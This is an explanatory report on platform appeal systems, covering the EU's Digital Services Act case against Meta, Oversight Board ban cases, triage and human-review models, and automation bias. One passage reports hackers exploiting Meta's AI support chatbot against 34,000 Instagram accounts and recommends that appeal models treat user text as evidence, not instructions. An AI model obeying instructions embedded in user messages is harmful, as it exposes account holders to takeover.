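The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta over Facebook and Instagram on 30 April 2024. It suspected that Meta had no effective internal system for complaints about moderation decisions, according to Eunews. It also planned to examine whether Meta's policy of showing political content to fewer people was compatible with users' rights to information and redress. Other parts of the case concerned the tool for reporting illegal content, researchers' access to data and the monitoring of elections. EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act* notes that the Commission relied on a preliminary analysis of Meta's September 2023 risk assessment and its answers to formal requests for information.

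On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It found that users appealing a decision could not explain why they disagreed or provide supporting evidence (The Brussels Times). It also found that Meta had added unnecessary steps to the process for reporting content and appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that confuse people or discourage them from finishing. Meta denied breaking the law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*). The Commission could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it had confirmed the breach. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts that maximum at more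 than €12 billion.

Meta offered changes instead, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The deadline therefore falls at the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times gives the main commitments:

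- The appeal form gets a text box for the user's explanation and accepts up to three files.
- People can reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20.
- Meta fills in the web address and the name of users who are signed in.
- People who report content choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and need not give a legal explanation.
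- Meta separates reports of illegal content from reports that someone broke its own rules.
- Meta removes emotionally manipulative wording, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

A Meta spokesperson told Fakti.bg (*Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*) that the changes followed "constructive discussions" and would give EU users more detailed ways to appeal. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission will close the relevant proceedings once Meta carries out the commitments, but The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has already adopted two closing decisions. The investigations into deceptive advertising, disinformation and the visibility of political content continue.

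The reduction in clicks could matter a great deal. If 5% of people gave up at each click, 36% would get through 20 clicks, 57% through 11 and 90% through two. The 5% is an assumption, and people reporting a threat against themselves will persist longer than people reporting a dubious advertisement. But any steady loss compounds in this way, including on a form that adds a page for each required field.

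The finding on appeals appears to conflict with Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), which reports that users have been able to add context to appeals involving any policy since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. The most likely explanation is that Meta offered a list of reasons to choose from, such as "it was a joke", and the Commission did not think this was enough. The commenter who criticised Meta's notices also wrote that the form had only an "appeal" button and no room for a written response. Meta may also not have offered the list for every kind of decision.

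A list of reasons for appealing is quick to complete and easy to translate, and it can show people exceptions they did not know about. But it only covers situations the designer thought of, and a dishonest user can choose whichever reason works best. A text box lets the clinic explain its photograph and a hacked user describe what happened, though it favours people who write well. The Oversight Board suggests offering both, and keeping the platform's reasons for its decision and any relevant exceptions visible while the user writes.

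Files such as a licence, an invoice or a police report let people prove what they could otherwise only assert, but they take time to read. If a quarter of the invented platform's appellants attached files, and each of those cases took reviewers four more minutes, the platform would need 165 reviewers instead of 124. If a platform adds an upload button without adding staff, its reviewers will skip the files. The commitments reported so far cover what users can submit, but whether reviewers read it depends on how Meta organises its reviews.

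### Appealing from outside the account

People whose accounts a platform has closed have the most to lose and are often the least able to appeal. In the account-ban case of 2026, some commenters told the Oversight Board that they could not download their own content. Others said they had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help. Some said Meta then disabled the new account because it forbids banned users from opening another.

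The Board upheld the ban in that case because it considered disabling the account the least intrusive way to keep the threatened journalist safe, but it criticised how Meta had handled the user's earlier violations. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board doubted that this penalty influences people who break the rules in ordinary posts, especially as only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. It suggested temporarily preventing such users from posting, which they would notice. It also thought faster action on the earlier violations might have given the user more chances to change his behaviour.

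Meta normally sends users several notices as they accumulate strikes before it bans them. Under what the Oversight Board calls the "one and done" approach, Meta disables an account after a single grave violation, so the user gets no warning before the ban. The appeal matters more in these cases because it is the only way to correct an error by the software. Many commenters described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. The Board objected that an appeal is not effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process, and it wanted borderline cases to get priority for human review.

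The Board's principles require that banned users can still see the reasons for the ban and appeal it. The simplest way is for the email or text message announcing the ban to link to a form that works without a login. The link should be unique to the user, so that strangers cannot discover who has been banned or appeal in their name. Someone who took over the account may have changed its email address, so the platform should send the notice to the previous address too. People who have lost access to both addresses will need another way to prove who they are, such as showing an identity document. Platforms should ask for an identity document only when other methods fail, because some wrongly banned people will not have one or will be afraid to send it.

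Because the case was a pilot, the Board addressed its principles to the whole industry and made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or reject. Board member Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board's guidance supports work Meta had already begun. In 2026 the company launched an AI support assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content, what appeals are open to them and what happens next. This could make notices much easier to understand if the assistant's answers match the written rules and people without an account can use it.

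Meta has since referred another ban to the Oversight Board, which announced the case on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The Instagram account's name contained a racial slur, and the only thing it had posted was a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, an early 20th-century Romanian fascist organisation. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta removed the picture and disabled the account. The announcement labels the case a user appeal, but Meta told the Board that the account holder had not appealed.

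Meta says it would have removed the image in this case from an ordinary post as a content violation, but that as a profile picture it also indicated the account's purpose. A historian banned for such a picture would need to contest both what the picture shows and what Meta inferred from it, so the notice would have to identify the picture and explain the inference. The Board has asked for public comments on how platforms should handle violations in names, pictures and descriptions, and on how much context and discretion should count.

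### Who does not appeal

The 750 comments are a poor guide to the people who stay silent. Everyone who commented knew about the Board and found its consultation, so the group probably includes few people who speak only a less common language or who accepted the ban because they assumed the software was right. Their complaints do suggest one reason people stay silent, since those who have seen an appeal fail within seconds may not try again.

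Others have too little at stake to appeal. Few people will spend ten minutes contesting the removal of a joke, and they may be right not to, although a strike makes the decision more serious than it looks. A small business that relies on its account for customers has far more at stake, and McConnell points out that ordinary users can lose all their photographs and past messages.

People harmed by other users can also give up. The Board observed that a user without the journalist's connections at Meta would have had no recourse. Any count of reports or appeals will leave out most people in that position.

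### Easier forms and weak appeals

An easier form brings in more appeals, both with and without merit. Suppose the invented platform improves its notice and form so that 25% of the people it wrongs appeal instead of 15%, while the appeal rate among rule-breakers rises from 2% to 3%. It would receive 40,000 more appeals with merit and 96,000 more without, and would need 190 reviewers instead of 124. At the average US wage of $20.44 an hour, each additional appeal with merit would cost about $6 in wages. If the rule-breakers' appeal rate tripled to 6%, the cost would be about $18. Either amount is small compared with the loss of a shop, but perhaps not compared with the demotion of a single post. A platform could therefore put the most effort into helping people appeal its most severe penalties.

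Bad-faith appeals come disproportionately from people who appeal repeatedly, so they need a different response. A platform can group appeals with identical text, or allow only one appeal per decision unless there is new evidence. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. These measures don't affect first-time appellants, whereas a fee or a long questionnaire burdens everyone. Writing quality is a poor filter because anyone can now have a language model write a fluent appeal.

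A platform can measure these effects by randomly assigning some of its decisions to the old form and some to the new one, both of which must meet the legal minimum. Suppose each group contains 100,000 of the invented platform's actions, about 4,000 of them wrongful. The old form brings in 600 appeals with merit and 1,920 without, and the new form brings in 800 and 2,400. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 37 in the appeals with merit, so the 200 extra ones are a real effect, though the new form also brings in 480 more appeals that fail. The platform does not have to recheck the decisions that nobody contested, because random assignment gives both groups about the same number of errors.

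A text box may also change how reviewers decide, so a rise in successful appeals in the test could mean either that more wronged people appealed or that reviewers understood their cases better. To separate these effects, two reviewers can decide the same appeals, one with the user's explanation and one without it, with only the decision made with the explanation taking effect. Counting how many people use the text box does not measure either effect.

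### How each fault appears in the data

Most intake faults leave traces in records that platforms already keep, such as the times when people open a notice, start a form and submit it.

| Fault | What appears in the records |
|---|---|
| People do not receive the notice | Few open it, and appeals are rare for one language or one type of contact detail, although rechecks find as many errors there as elsewhere |
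| The notice is vague | Many people open the form but do not finish, and many explanations ask what the violation was or defend the wrong post |
| Banned users cannot reach the form | The appeal rate falls as the penalty gets heavier, although people have more to lose |
| The form is too long | People leave at the same step, and more of them do so on phones or in translation |
| The window is too short | Appeals bunch up in the last days, and many late ones would have succeeded |
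| There is no room for evidence | Outside bodies often reverse decisions because of documents that the platform never saw |
| Nobody reads the explanation | Rejections arrive within seconds, and withholding the text from reviewers does not change their decisions |
| A few people flood the system | Appeals rise sharply but successful ones do not, and much of the increase comes from a small number of accounts |

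Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. A low appeal rate for heavy penalties might mean that the platform disables accounts only when the evidence is overwhelming, so few people have anything to contest. The platform can check this by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If many of them were wrongful, the problem is the notice or the form. The public can look into this only if platforms publish separate figures for account bans. The Oversight Board wants platforms to go further and report "one and done" bans separately.

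## Deciding which appeals a machine may handle

Triage means sorting appeals by urgency, stakes and likelihood of error to decide who or what will read each one, and how soon. It matters most during a backlog, because a team that is keeping up can reach nearly every appeal quickly in any order.

### Sorting what arrives

The platform first sets aside appeals that do not need a separate review. When 215 people appealed the removal of the Colombian cartoon, one careful decision on the cartoon's entry in the image bank could have settled nearly all of their cases. Staff can merge repeated appeals from one user against the same decision. If an appeal is incomplete, the platform can ask for the missing item and keep the user's place in the queue, since rejecting the appeal outright would penalise people for a confusing form.

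The platform then ranks the remaining appeals by stakes and urgency. Stakes are what the user loses if the restriction was wrongful, and what other people lose if a real violation returns. Urgency is how quickly those losses grow. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) describes a New Zealand wedding photographer, Stan McDowall, whose account Meta suspended in May under a rule against exploiting people for profit. He believes a post looking for a paid babysitter caused the suspension. He could not pause his Facebook advertisements, so Meta kept charging him for them, and by the end of October he estimated that he had missed over NZ$6,000 in bookings. His loss grew every week, while a post about an election loses most of its value on polling day.

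The platform also needs *p*, the chance that the action was wrongful. It cannot simply reuse the classifier's original estimate, because an appeal is itself evidence of a mistake. If *e* is the chance of error before anyone appeals, and *w* and *r* are the same two appeal rates as in the caseload formula, then after an appeal

*p* = *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*]

On the hypothetical platform, users appeal 15% of wrongful actions and 2% of correct ones. An appeal therefore raises the probability that an action was wrongful from 1% to 7%, or from 10% to 45%. The platform can refine this estimate using the user's explanation and the overturn rate of earlier appeals involving the same classifier, rule and language.

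A simple way to combine these quantities, taken from queueing theory, is to multiply *p* by the harm each day of waiting does to a wronged user, then divide by the minutes the review will take. A closed shop losing 100 units a day, with *p* at 0.3 and a five-minute review, scores 6. A demoted post losing 2 units a day, with *p* at 0.6 and a one-minute review, scores 1.2. The shop goes first even though its owner is less likely to be right.

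Finally, the platform assigns each appeal to software, a generalist or a specialist. Specialists should get appeals that depend on a less common language, a point of law or professional knowledge, such as the medical knowledge needed to tell whether a photograph shows surgery. If generalists nearly always pass a certain kind of case to specialists, sending it to generalists first only adds delay.

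### Who waits longest

In the invented platform's surge, appeals triple for one month. The table shows the longest wait after the surge under different orders of review.

| Order of review | Who waits longest | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| By arrival | People who appeal on the last day of the surge, whatever they stand to lose | 46 days |
| The most urgent 10% first, the rest by arrival | Non-urgent appellants on the last day | 50 days |
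| The most urgent 30% first, the rest by arrival | Non-urgent appellants on the last day | 62 days |
| Strictly by *p*, highest first | People whose appeals the software considers weakest | About ten months |

Reviewing the most urgent tenth of appeals first delays the other appeals by at most four days, and the urgent cases hardly wait. The benefit disappears if the platform marks too many cases as urgent. If half the appeals in the surge had priority, they would exceed the team's capacity for the month, and urgent cases would have to wait too.

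Ranking strictly by *p* is much riskier. Some of the people at the bottom of the list did nothing wrong but were rated as likely guilty by the software, and new appeals keep overtaking theirs. The platform can prevent this by raising each appeal's rank for every day it waits, or by moving it to the front after a fixed period. Reviewing appeals in order of arrival is easy for anyone to understand, and users can't move up the queue by exaggerating. Under a priority rule, the platform should therefore estimate stakes from its own records, such as a shop's recent sales, as well as from what users claim.

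### When a person should decide

Let *C*w be the cost of leaving a wrongful action in place, *C*v the cost of restoring a real violation, and *c* the cost of a human review. Refusing an appeal has an expected cost of *pC*w, and granting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*v. Restoring is therefore better than refusing when

*p* > *C*v/(*C*v + *C*w)

Software that always chooses the better option still leaves an expected cost equal to the smaller of *pC*w and (1 − *p*)*C*v. A reviewer who is always right would remove that cost but would cost *c*. A person should therefore decide when the expected cost exceeds *c*, that is, when *p* lies between *c*/*C*w and 1 − *c*/*C*v.

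If *C*w is 1, *C*v is 3 and *c* is 0.2, people review appeals with *p* between 0.20 and 0.93. Software refuses appeals below that range and grants those above it. Human review is most valuable when *p* is 0.75, where refusing and granting an appeal both have an expected loss of 0.75.

The range depends heavily on the stakes. In the following illustrations, a review always costs 0.2.

| Case | *C*w | *C*v | A person decides when *p* is |
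|---|---|---|---|
| Removed post | 1 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| Shop closed over a mislabelled listing | 10 | 3 | 0.02 to 0.93 |
| Account closed for threats | 10 | 30 | 0.02 to 0.993 |
| Demoted joke | 0.1 | 0.3 | Never |

Under this rule, nearly every appeal against an account closure should go to a person, even if the software is 95% sure that the ban was right. The Oversight Board's call to prioritise human review in borderline cases covers appeals where the software is unsure, but would miss many of the appeals against account closures.

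The platform should also weigh errors on appeal as it did in its original decision. A deletion threshold of 0.95 implies that wrongly deleting a post is nineteen times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, so the platform should prefer restoring to refusing as soon as *p*, the probability that the deletion was wrong, exceeds 0.05. Requiring 0.75 instead puts a much heavier burden on the user than the original threshold implies.

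To see the effect on workload, suppose the invented platform applies the first row of the table to all 252,000 monthly appeals:

- Software refuses 150,000 appeals with an average *p* of 0.04, and 6,000 of these refusals are wrong.
- People read 72,000 appeals with an average *p* of 0.35.
- Software grants 30,000 appeals with an average *p* of 0.96, and restores 1,200 real violations.

At three minutes each, the 72,000 appeals need 35 reviewers instead of 124, though they would need more than 35 if uncertain cases take longer. The software's mistakes cost 9,600 units, while having people read the other 180,000 appeals would cost 36,000. Automation is therefore better overall under the rule, although 6,000 people a month lose a valid appeal that no person has read.

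Assuming that reviewers are always right makes human review look better than it is. If they erred in 10% of cases in each direction, the range for a removed post would shrink from 0.20–0.93 to 0.42–0.89. The estimate of *p* must also be sound. Among appeals that the software scores at 0.10, experts should find about one in ten justified, and the platform should test this separately for each language and rule.

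### How the European ban changes the rule

The Digital Services Act bans deciding complaints by software alone, so the platform can no longer save the cost of a review by letting software refuse appeals with a low *p*. The ban covers decisions on complaints in general, so as worded it also applies to automatic restorations, although a user who wins has no reason to object.

The strict reading of Article 20(6) requires a person in every decision. If each appeal took three minutes, the hypothetical platform would then need all 124 reviewers, or 109 if regulators allowed automatic restorations and required people only for refusals. The looser reading would let staff supervise the system by setting its thresholds, checking samples and stepping in when something went wrong. The platform would then need only the 35 reviewers, plus any extra staff for those checks.

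The word "supervision" favours the looser reading. Supporters of the strict reading can reply that somebody supervises almost every system, so the ban on purely automated decisions would add little if supervision were enough. The strict reading also fits the purpose of an appeal better, because a platform may already make the original decision without human involvement.

Following the strict reading would be a substantial expense, but the volume of appeals does not make it impossible. EU users made 165 million appeals over about two years. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 3,400 full-time reviewers across all platforms, fewer than the moderators TikTok alone had for the EU in early 2026. The real number would be higher because appeals come in surges and some are in less common languages.

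A cheaper arrangement, between these readings, is for software to recommend a refusal and a person to confirm it. If each confirmation took 20 seconds, the invented platform would need eight more reviewers to check all 150,000 low-*p* refusals. Whether this satisfies the law should depend on whether the reviewers can overrule the software and actually do so. About 6,000 of those refusals are wrong, so if the reviewers reversed only a few dozen a month, the software would in practice be making the decisions.

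If the law requires a person to review every appeal, a platform can still use *p* to decide how much attention each one gets. An appeal with a low *p* might get a short review, and one in the uncertain range a long one. Where the law has no such requirement, the platform may also use *p* to decide whether a person reviews an appeal at all.

### Learning when to hand over a case

The threshold rule needs estimates of *p* and the costs, which a system can learn from past decisions, an approach called learning to defer. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of ways to combine human and machine decisions, describes a classifier that predicts the answer and a policy that determines when to pass the case to a person. Training minimises the total cost of the machine's errors in the cases it keeps and human decisions in the cases it hands over. Developers can train the classifier first and then the policy,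 or train both together. Training them together lets the classifier focus on cases that people handle badly.

Lykouris and Weng also account for the queue of posts awaiting review. They calculate the loss from leaving a post to software by taking the expected harm of keeping that type of post up or of removing it, whichever is smaller, and multiplying it by how long people will view the post. This corresponds to the smaller of *pC*w and (1 − *p*)*C*v. They replace the fixed review cost with the number of similar posts already waiting.

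In the earlier illustration, if a surge raises the effective cost of a review from 0.2 to 0.5, people take only the appeals with *p* between 0.50 and 0.83. If the cost rises above 0.75, they take none. In the EU, however, a platform under the strict reading could not respond to a surge by taking people off appeals, so it would have to shorten reviews, make users wait longer or hire more reviewers.

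Lykouris and Weng also show that sending borderline cases to people can waste their time. If half the posts of one type each do 1 unit of harm and the other half each do 1 unit of good, software that can identify only the type has to guess, and loses an average of 0.5 units per post. In another type, one post in ten does 20 units of harm and the rest each do 5 units of good. Leaving them all up is the better automatic choice, but it still loses an average of 2 units per post. A reviewer therefore prevents four times as much harm by reading posts of the second type, even though they are less borderline. Appeals against account closures can be similar, because most closures may be right but the wrongful ones ruinous.

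The system learns only from the cases that people review. If it wrongly refuses medical photographs and nobody reviews those refusals, it will keep making the same mistake with high confidence. When Lykouris and Weng's algorithm is still too uncertain about how to classify a type of post, it sends an example to a queue that reviewers must handle first. The queue holds only one post at a time so that learning does not use up the team's capacity. Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed group of reviewers for labelling, because that wastes time when the number of posts changes.

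An appeals team should still check a small random sample of the software's decisions, including high-confidence ones. If the invented platform's experts rechecked 1,000 of the 150,000 automatic refusals each month, they should find about 40 mistakes, give or take 6. At three minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours, less than half of one reviewer's monthly hours. A rise to 80 mistakes would show that something had gone wrong, even if no single type of appeal looked uncertain.

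Other researchers have dropped the assumption that people are always right, or trained systems to choose among several experts. Both changes suit appeals, where the choice is often between a generalist who is available now and a specialist who is available next week. But this requires estimates of how often each reviewer errs on each type of case, which take many appeals whose correct outcome is known. There may never be enough of these appeals for a rarely applied rule in a language with few speakers.

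### Language models as reviewers

A large language model might seem better suited to appeals than a classifier that produces only a score, because it can read a user's explanation and give reasons in ordinary language. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has begun testing moderation tools built on such models. In The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts claims that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations.

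These figures are relative, come from the company itself, and concern moderation in general. If staff erred in 10% of cases, a 13% reduction would bring the error rate to 8.7%. A platform cannot assume that a model will keep its advantage on appeals, where a much larger share of the first system's decisions are wrong. On the invented platform, a reviewer that refused every appeal would be right 76% of the time without correcting any errors. Tests of an appeal reviewer therefore need to report separately how many wrongful actions the reviewer reverses and how many real violations it restores.

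Even an accurate model can be a poor second reviewer if it shares the first model's errors. Suppose a model errs on 10% of posts overall but on half of the posts that the first model got wrong, because both learned from similar data. It would reverse 30,000 of the invented platform's 60,000 wrongful actions under appeal, rather than the 54,000 it would reverse if its errors were independent of the first model's. Meta says it compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than existing methods. For appeals, the decisive test would compare them on past wrongful actions that the original software had taken with confidence.

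Meta's claims about language coverage are also hard to apply to appeals. Meta (2026) says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them as needed. This could help people whose appeals would otherwise go to a reviewer relying on machine translation. But a system can make far more mistakes in some of the languages it covers than in others, and Meta's announcement gives no error rates by language.

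A platform should test separately whether the model is consistent, because two users with the same case should get the same answer. The platform can submit an appeal several times, translate it, or rewrite it in clumsier prose without changing the facts. If the outcome changes, the model is responding to something irrelevant. A model can be consistently wrong, so the platform still needs to compare the model's decisions with those of experts.

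Software that reads messages from strangers and can change accounts is also a target for attack. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. An appeal model should therefore treat the user's text as evidence, never as instructions, and should not be able to change an account's email address or password.

The evidence supports using language models to summarise an appeal, translate it, find the relevant exception and estimate *p*. It is much too weak to justify letting them make final refusals when a mistake would take away someone's livelihood. Automatic restoration is easier to defend when the possible harm is small, because a wrong refusal in such cases hurts a person who has already asked for help.

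### Appeals that end within minutes

On 24 September 2026, Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, without warning. One account was 20 years old. She told The Canadian Press that she could reach only AI chatbots, which did not resolve the problem (*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026). TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, relaying an interview with CBC News, reports that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her she could not appeal again. She never learned which rule she had supposedly broken.

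Meta had not replied when The Canadian Press published its story. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), the company later pointed the agency to a page about its support tools without directly answering its questions, and did not respond to CBC. So it is unclear whether a person saw Ault's appeal.

Another user, a Quebec entrepreneur named Chalikias, expected a review to take up to 48 hours but received a rejection in less than two minutes, according to a CTV News story reposted on the forum dn.ca. Meta had accused Chalikias of violating its rules on child sexual exploitation. Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ facing a similar accusation, told CTV News that Meta had promised an answer in one to two days and that he was still waiting after about 130 days.

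How long an appeal takes does not prove whether a person was involved in the decision. Moderators often decide an item in under a minute, and a large team with spare capacity can pick up a new case almost at once. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with her husband, waited a week before Meta denied her appeal, but The Next Web describes the denial as automated. The couple run the business from Portugal, so the European ban would apply to their appeal. A record of who decided it would show whether Meta had complied.

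Meta's statements differ in how firmly they commit the company to human review. One page from March 2026 says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but the company's announcement that month says only that people will "continue to play a key role". The Next Web reports that Meta said it would give AI more power to handle appeals. All three statements could be true if software rejects some appeals before they reach the people who make final decisions, but users would reasonably regard such a rejection as final.

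Roberts also replied that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times raised with the company. This responds to the charge that the new tools caused those bans, but does not explain why users could not get them corrected. Hackers had taken over the accounts of one of these users, Athenia Rodney, whom Meta accused of posting child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, but recovered her accounts only after the newspaper intervened. A Baltimore County family likewise received an apology from Meta ("We got this wrong") only after a television station took up their case, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

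Reporters choose cases in which the user looks innocent, so these stories cannot show how often Meta's appeals fail, but they suggest that the company could recognise some of its mistakes once a journalist pointed them out. A sound triage system would have sent those accounts to a human reviewer earlier, because the penalty was severe and, in Rodney's case, the user had offered evidence of her identity.

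Platforms could resolve much of the dispute by stating in each appeal decision whether a person made it and recording how long that person had the case open. The Oversight Board wants platforms to tell banned users what part automation played in reviewing their accounts. FutureFive reported on 30 October 2026 that Meta did not answer when the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ asked whether it would adopt the Board's proposals.

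## Making human review a real second look

A reviewer who only repeats the software's answer makes an appeal slower and more expensive without correcting any errors. The benefit of human review depends on how often reviewers reverse wrongful actions and how often they mistakenly reverse correct ones.

On the invented platform, 60,000 of the 252,000 monthly appeals have merit. Suppose careful reviewers reverse 85% of the wrongful actions and 5% of the correct ones, while deferential reviewers, who mostly accept the software's decision, reverse only 40% and 1%.

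| Monthly result | Careful reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful actions reversed | 51,000 | 24,000 |
| Correct actions reversed by mistake | 9,600 | 1,920 |
| Overturn rate | 24% | 10% |
| Share of all 400,000 errors corrected | 13% | 6% |
| Wronged people refused | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 5% | 16% |

The careful reviewers correct 27,000 more errors than the deferential ones but also restore 7,680 more violations. That is worthwhile unless restoring a violation does more than 3.5 times as much harm as leaving a wrongful action in place.

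A platform cannot judge how good its reviewers are from the overturn rate. Reviewers who reversed 24% of appeals at random would have the same overturn rate as careful reviewers, but they would correct only 14,400 errors and restore about 46,000 rule-breakers.

### Why reviewers agree with the software

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. In an appeal, the main danger is following wrong advice. If the screen shows the label "hate speech", a reviewer may read the post looking for hatred and miss that the user was quoting an insult to condemn it.

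The same report describes an experiment that resembles moderation fairly closely, in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A moderation tool can likewise discourage corrections if upholding a decision takes one click but reversing it requires a written reason.

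In 2019, Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a later review of this and similar research, Green (2022) accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but finds that they usually depart from it in the wrong cases. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

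Professionals doing their own jobs may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Moderators know their work, as the experts did, but those with strict speed targets also have the online workers' incentive to finish quickly.

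*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports mixed earlier findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. But even an unbiased reviewer can fail when hurried, because reading an explanation, opening a file or watching a whole video takes time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green makes this point about Gmail account bans, where human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

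Government adjudicators report the same difficulty. In 2008, 65% of US asylum officers said they had too little time to examine cases thoroughly, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021). In 2013 the Social Security Administration limited each of its judges to 960 decisions a year, partly to protect quality. A maximum for appeal reviewers would protect users more than the minimum output that platforms normally set for moderators.

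Even an unhurried and unbiased reviewer will repeat an error if the information needed to correct it is missing. The US system for veterans' disability benefits offers a rough comparison, because veterans can choose between kinds of review, one of which, Higher-Level Review, doesn't let them add evidence. Hennings, in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, reports that this route has the lowest success rate and attributes this to the ban on new evidence. Veterans who choose it may also have weaker cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new evidence.

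### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which they mostly can't. The policies then make a bad algorithm look safe, and the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer when it causes harm.

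In his reading of the research, common remedies do not work well either. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Explaining an algorithm's answer can make people trust the answer more, even when it is wrong. American judges often override risk scores, but usually to detain more people, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

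Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both before the agency could use the algorithm. Platforms have no equivalent of democratic approval, but they could publish evidence that their own oversight works.

Green's critique applies only partly to appeals. Most of his evidence concerns people making a first decision with an algorithm's advice. An appeal reviewer can also have the user's explanation, and on the invented platform 24% of the cases that reach a reviewer are mistakes, compared with 4% of all actions. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So human review can work, but a platform that relies on it should have to show that it does.

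### Changing what the reviewer sees and can do

If a person made or confirmed the first decision, somebody else should hear the appeal, preferably from another team, since colleagues learn the same habits. A new reviewer does not guarantee a better answer. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two judges in one US disability office who granted 89% and 19% of claims, although both dealt with the same population of claimants. A platform should therefore periodically give the same cases to several reviewers and investigate large differences.

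Reviewers should also decide each case afresh. If the platform asks them whether the original decision was reasonable, they may uphold a removal they would not have made. It is better to ask them whether the post breaks the rule.

The first verdict is hard to hide from reviewers, because every case in an appeals queue began with a restriction. The platform can mix in posts that it left up and ask reviewers which rule, if any, each post breaks. If one case in ten were such a post, the invented platform would need 138 reviewers instead of 124. The platform should also hide the classifier's score and the suspected rule, at least until the reviewer has recorded an answer. It can withhold the user's earlier strikes until then too, since some of them may also be wrongful.

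*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a procedure that platforms could copy. Participants classified aircraft in ten scenarios, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The experimenters randomised who gave the advice, how confident it was and whether it was right. A platform that records both answers can count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* treats as the clearest sign of automation bias. If reviewers correctly judge 850 of 1,000 wrongful actions before they see the software's verdict but only 650 afterwards, 200 fewer users get a correction, and the platform should let the first answer stand.

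The user's explanation should appear beside the post, since a reviewer under pressure may not open a separate tab. For severe penalties, the platform can require reviewers to record how they dealt with the user's main point. Writing this record takes time, but it gives the user an answer and the next reviewer something to check.

Reviewers need authority to reverse the decision and everything that followed from it, including strikes, lost features and copies in an image bank. They also need a way to send a case to a specialist without hurting their speed figures. Otherwise, a reviewer who does not understand a medical photograph or a regional insult has a reason to guess.

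### Two reviewers for severe penalties

Whether a second reader helps the user depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. Of 1,000 appeals against account closures on the invented platform, 240 have merit. Each reader reverses 85% of wrongful closures and 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrongful closures reversed | Rule-breakers restored | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
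| One reader decides | 204 | 38 | 1,000 |
| Either of two can reverse | 235 | 74 | 2,000 |
| Both must agree to reverse | 173 | 2 | 2,000 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 225 | 6 | 2,133 |

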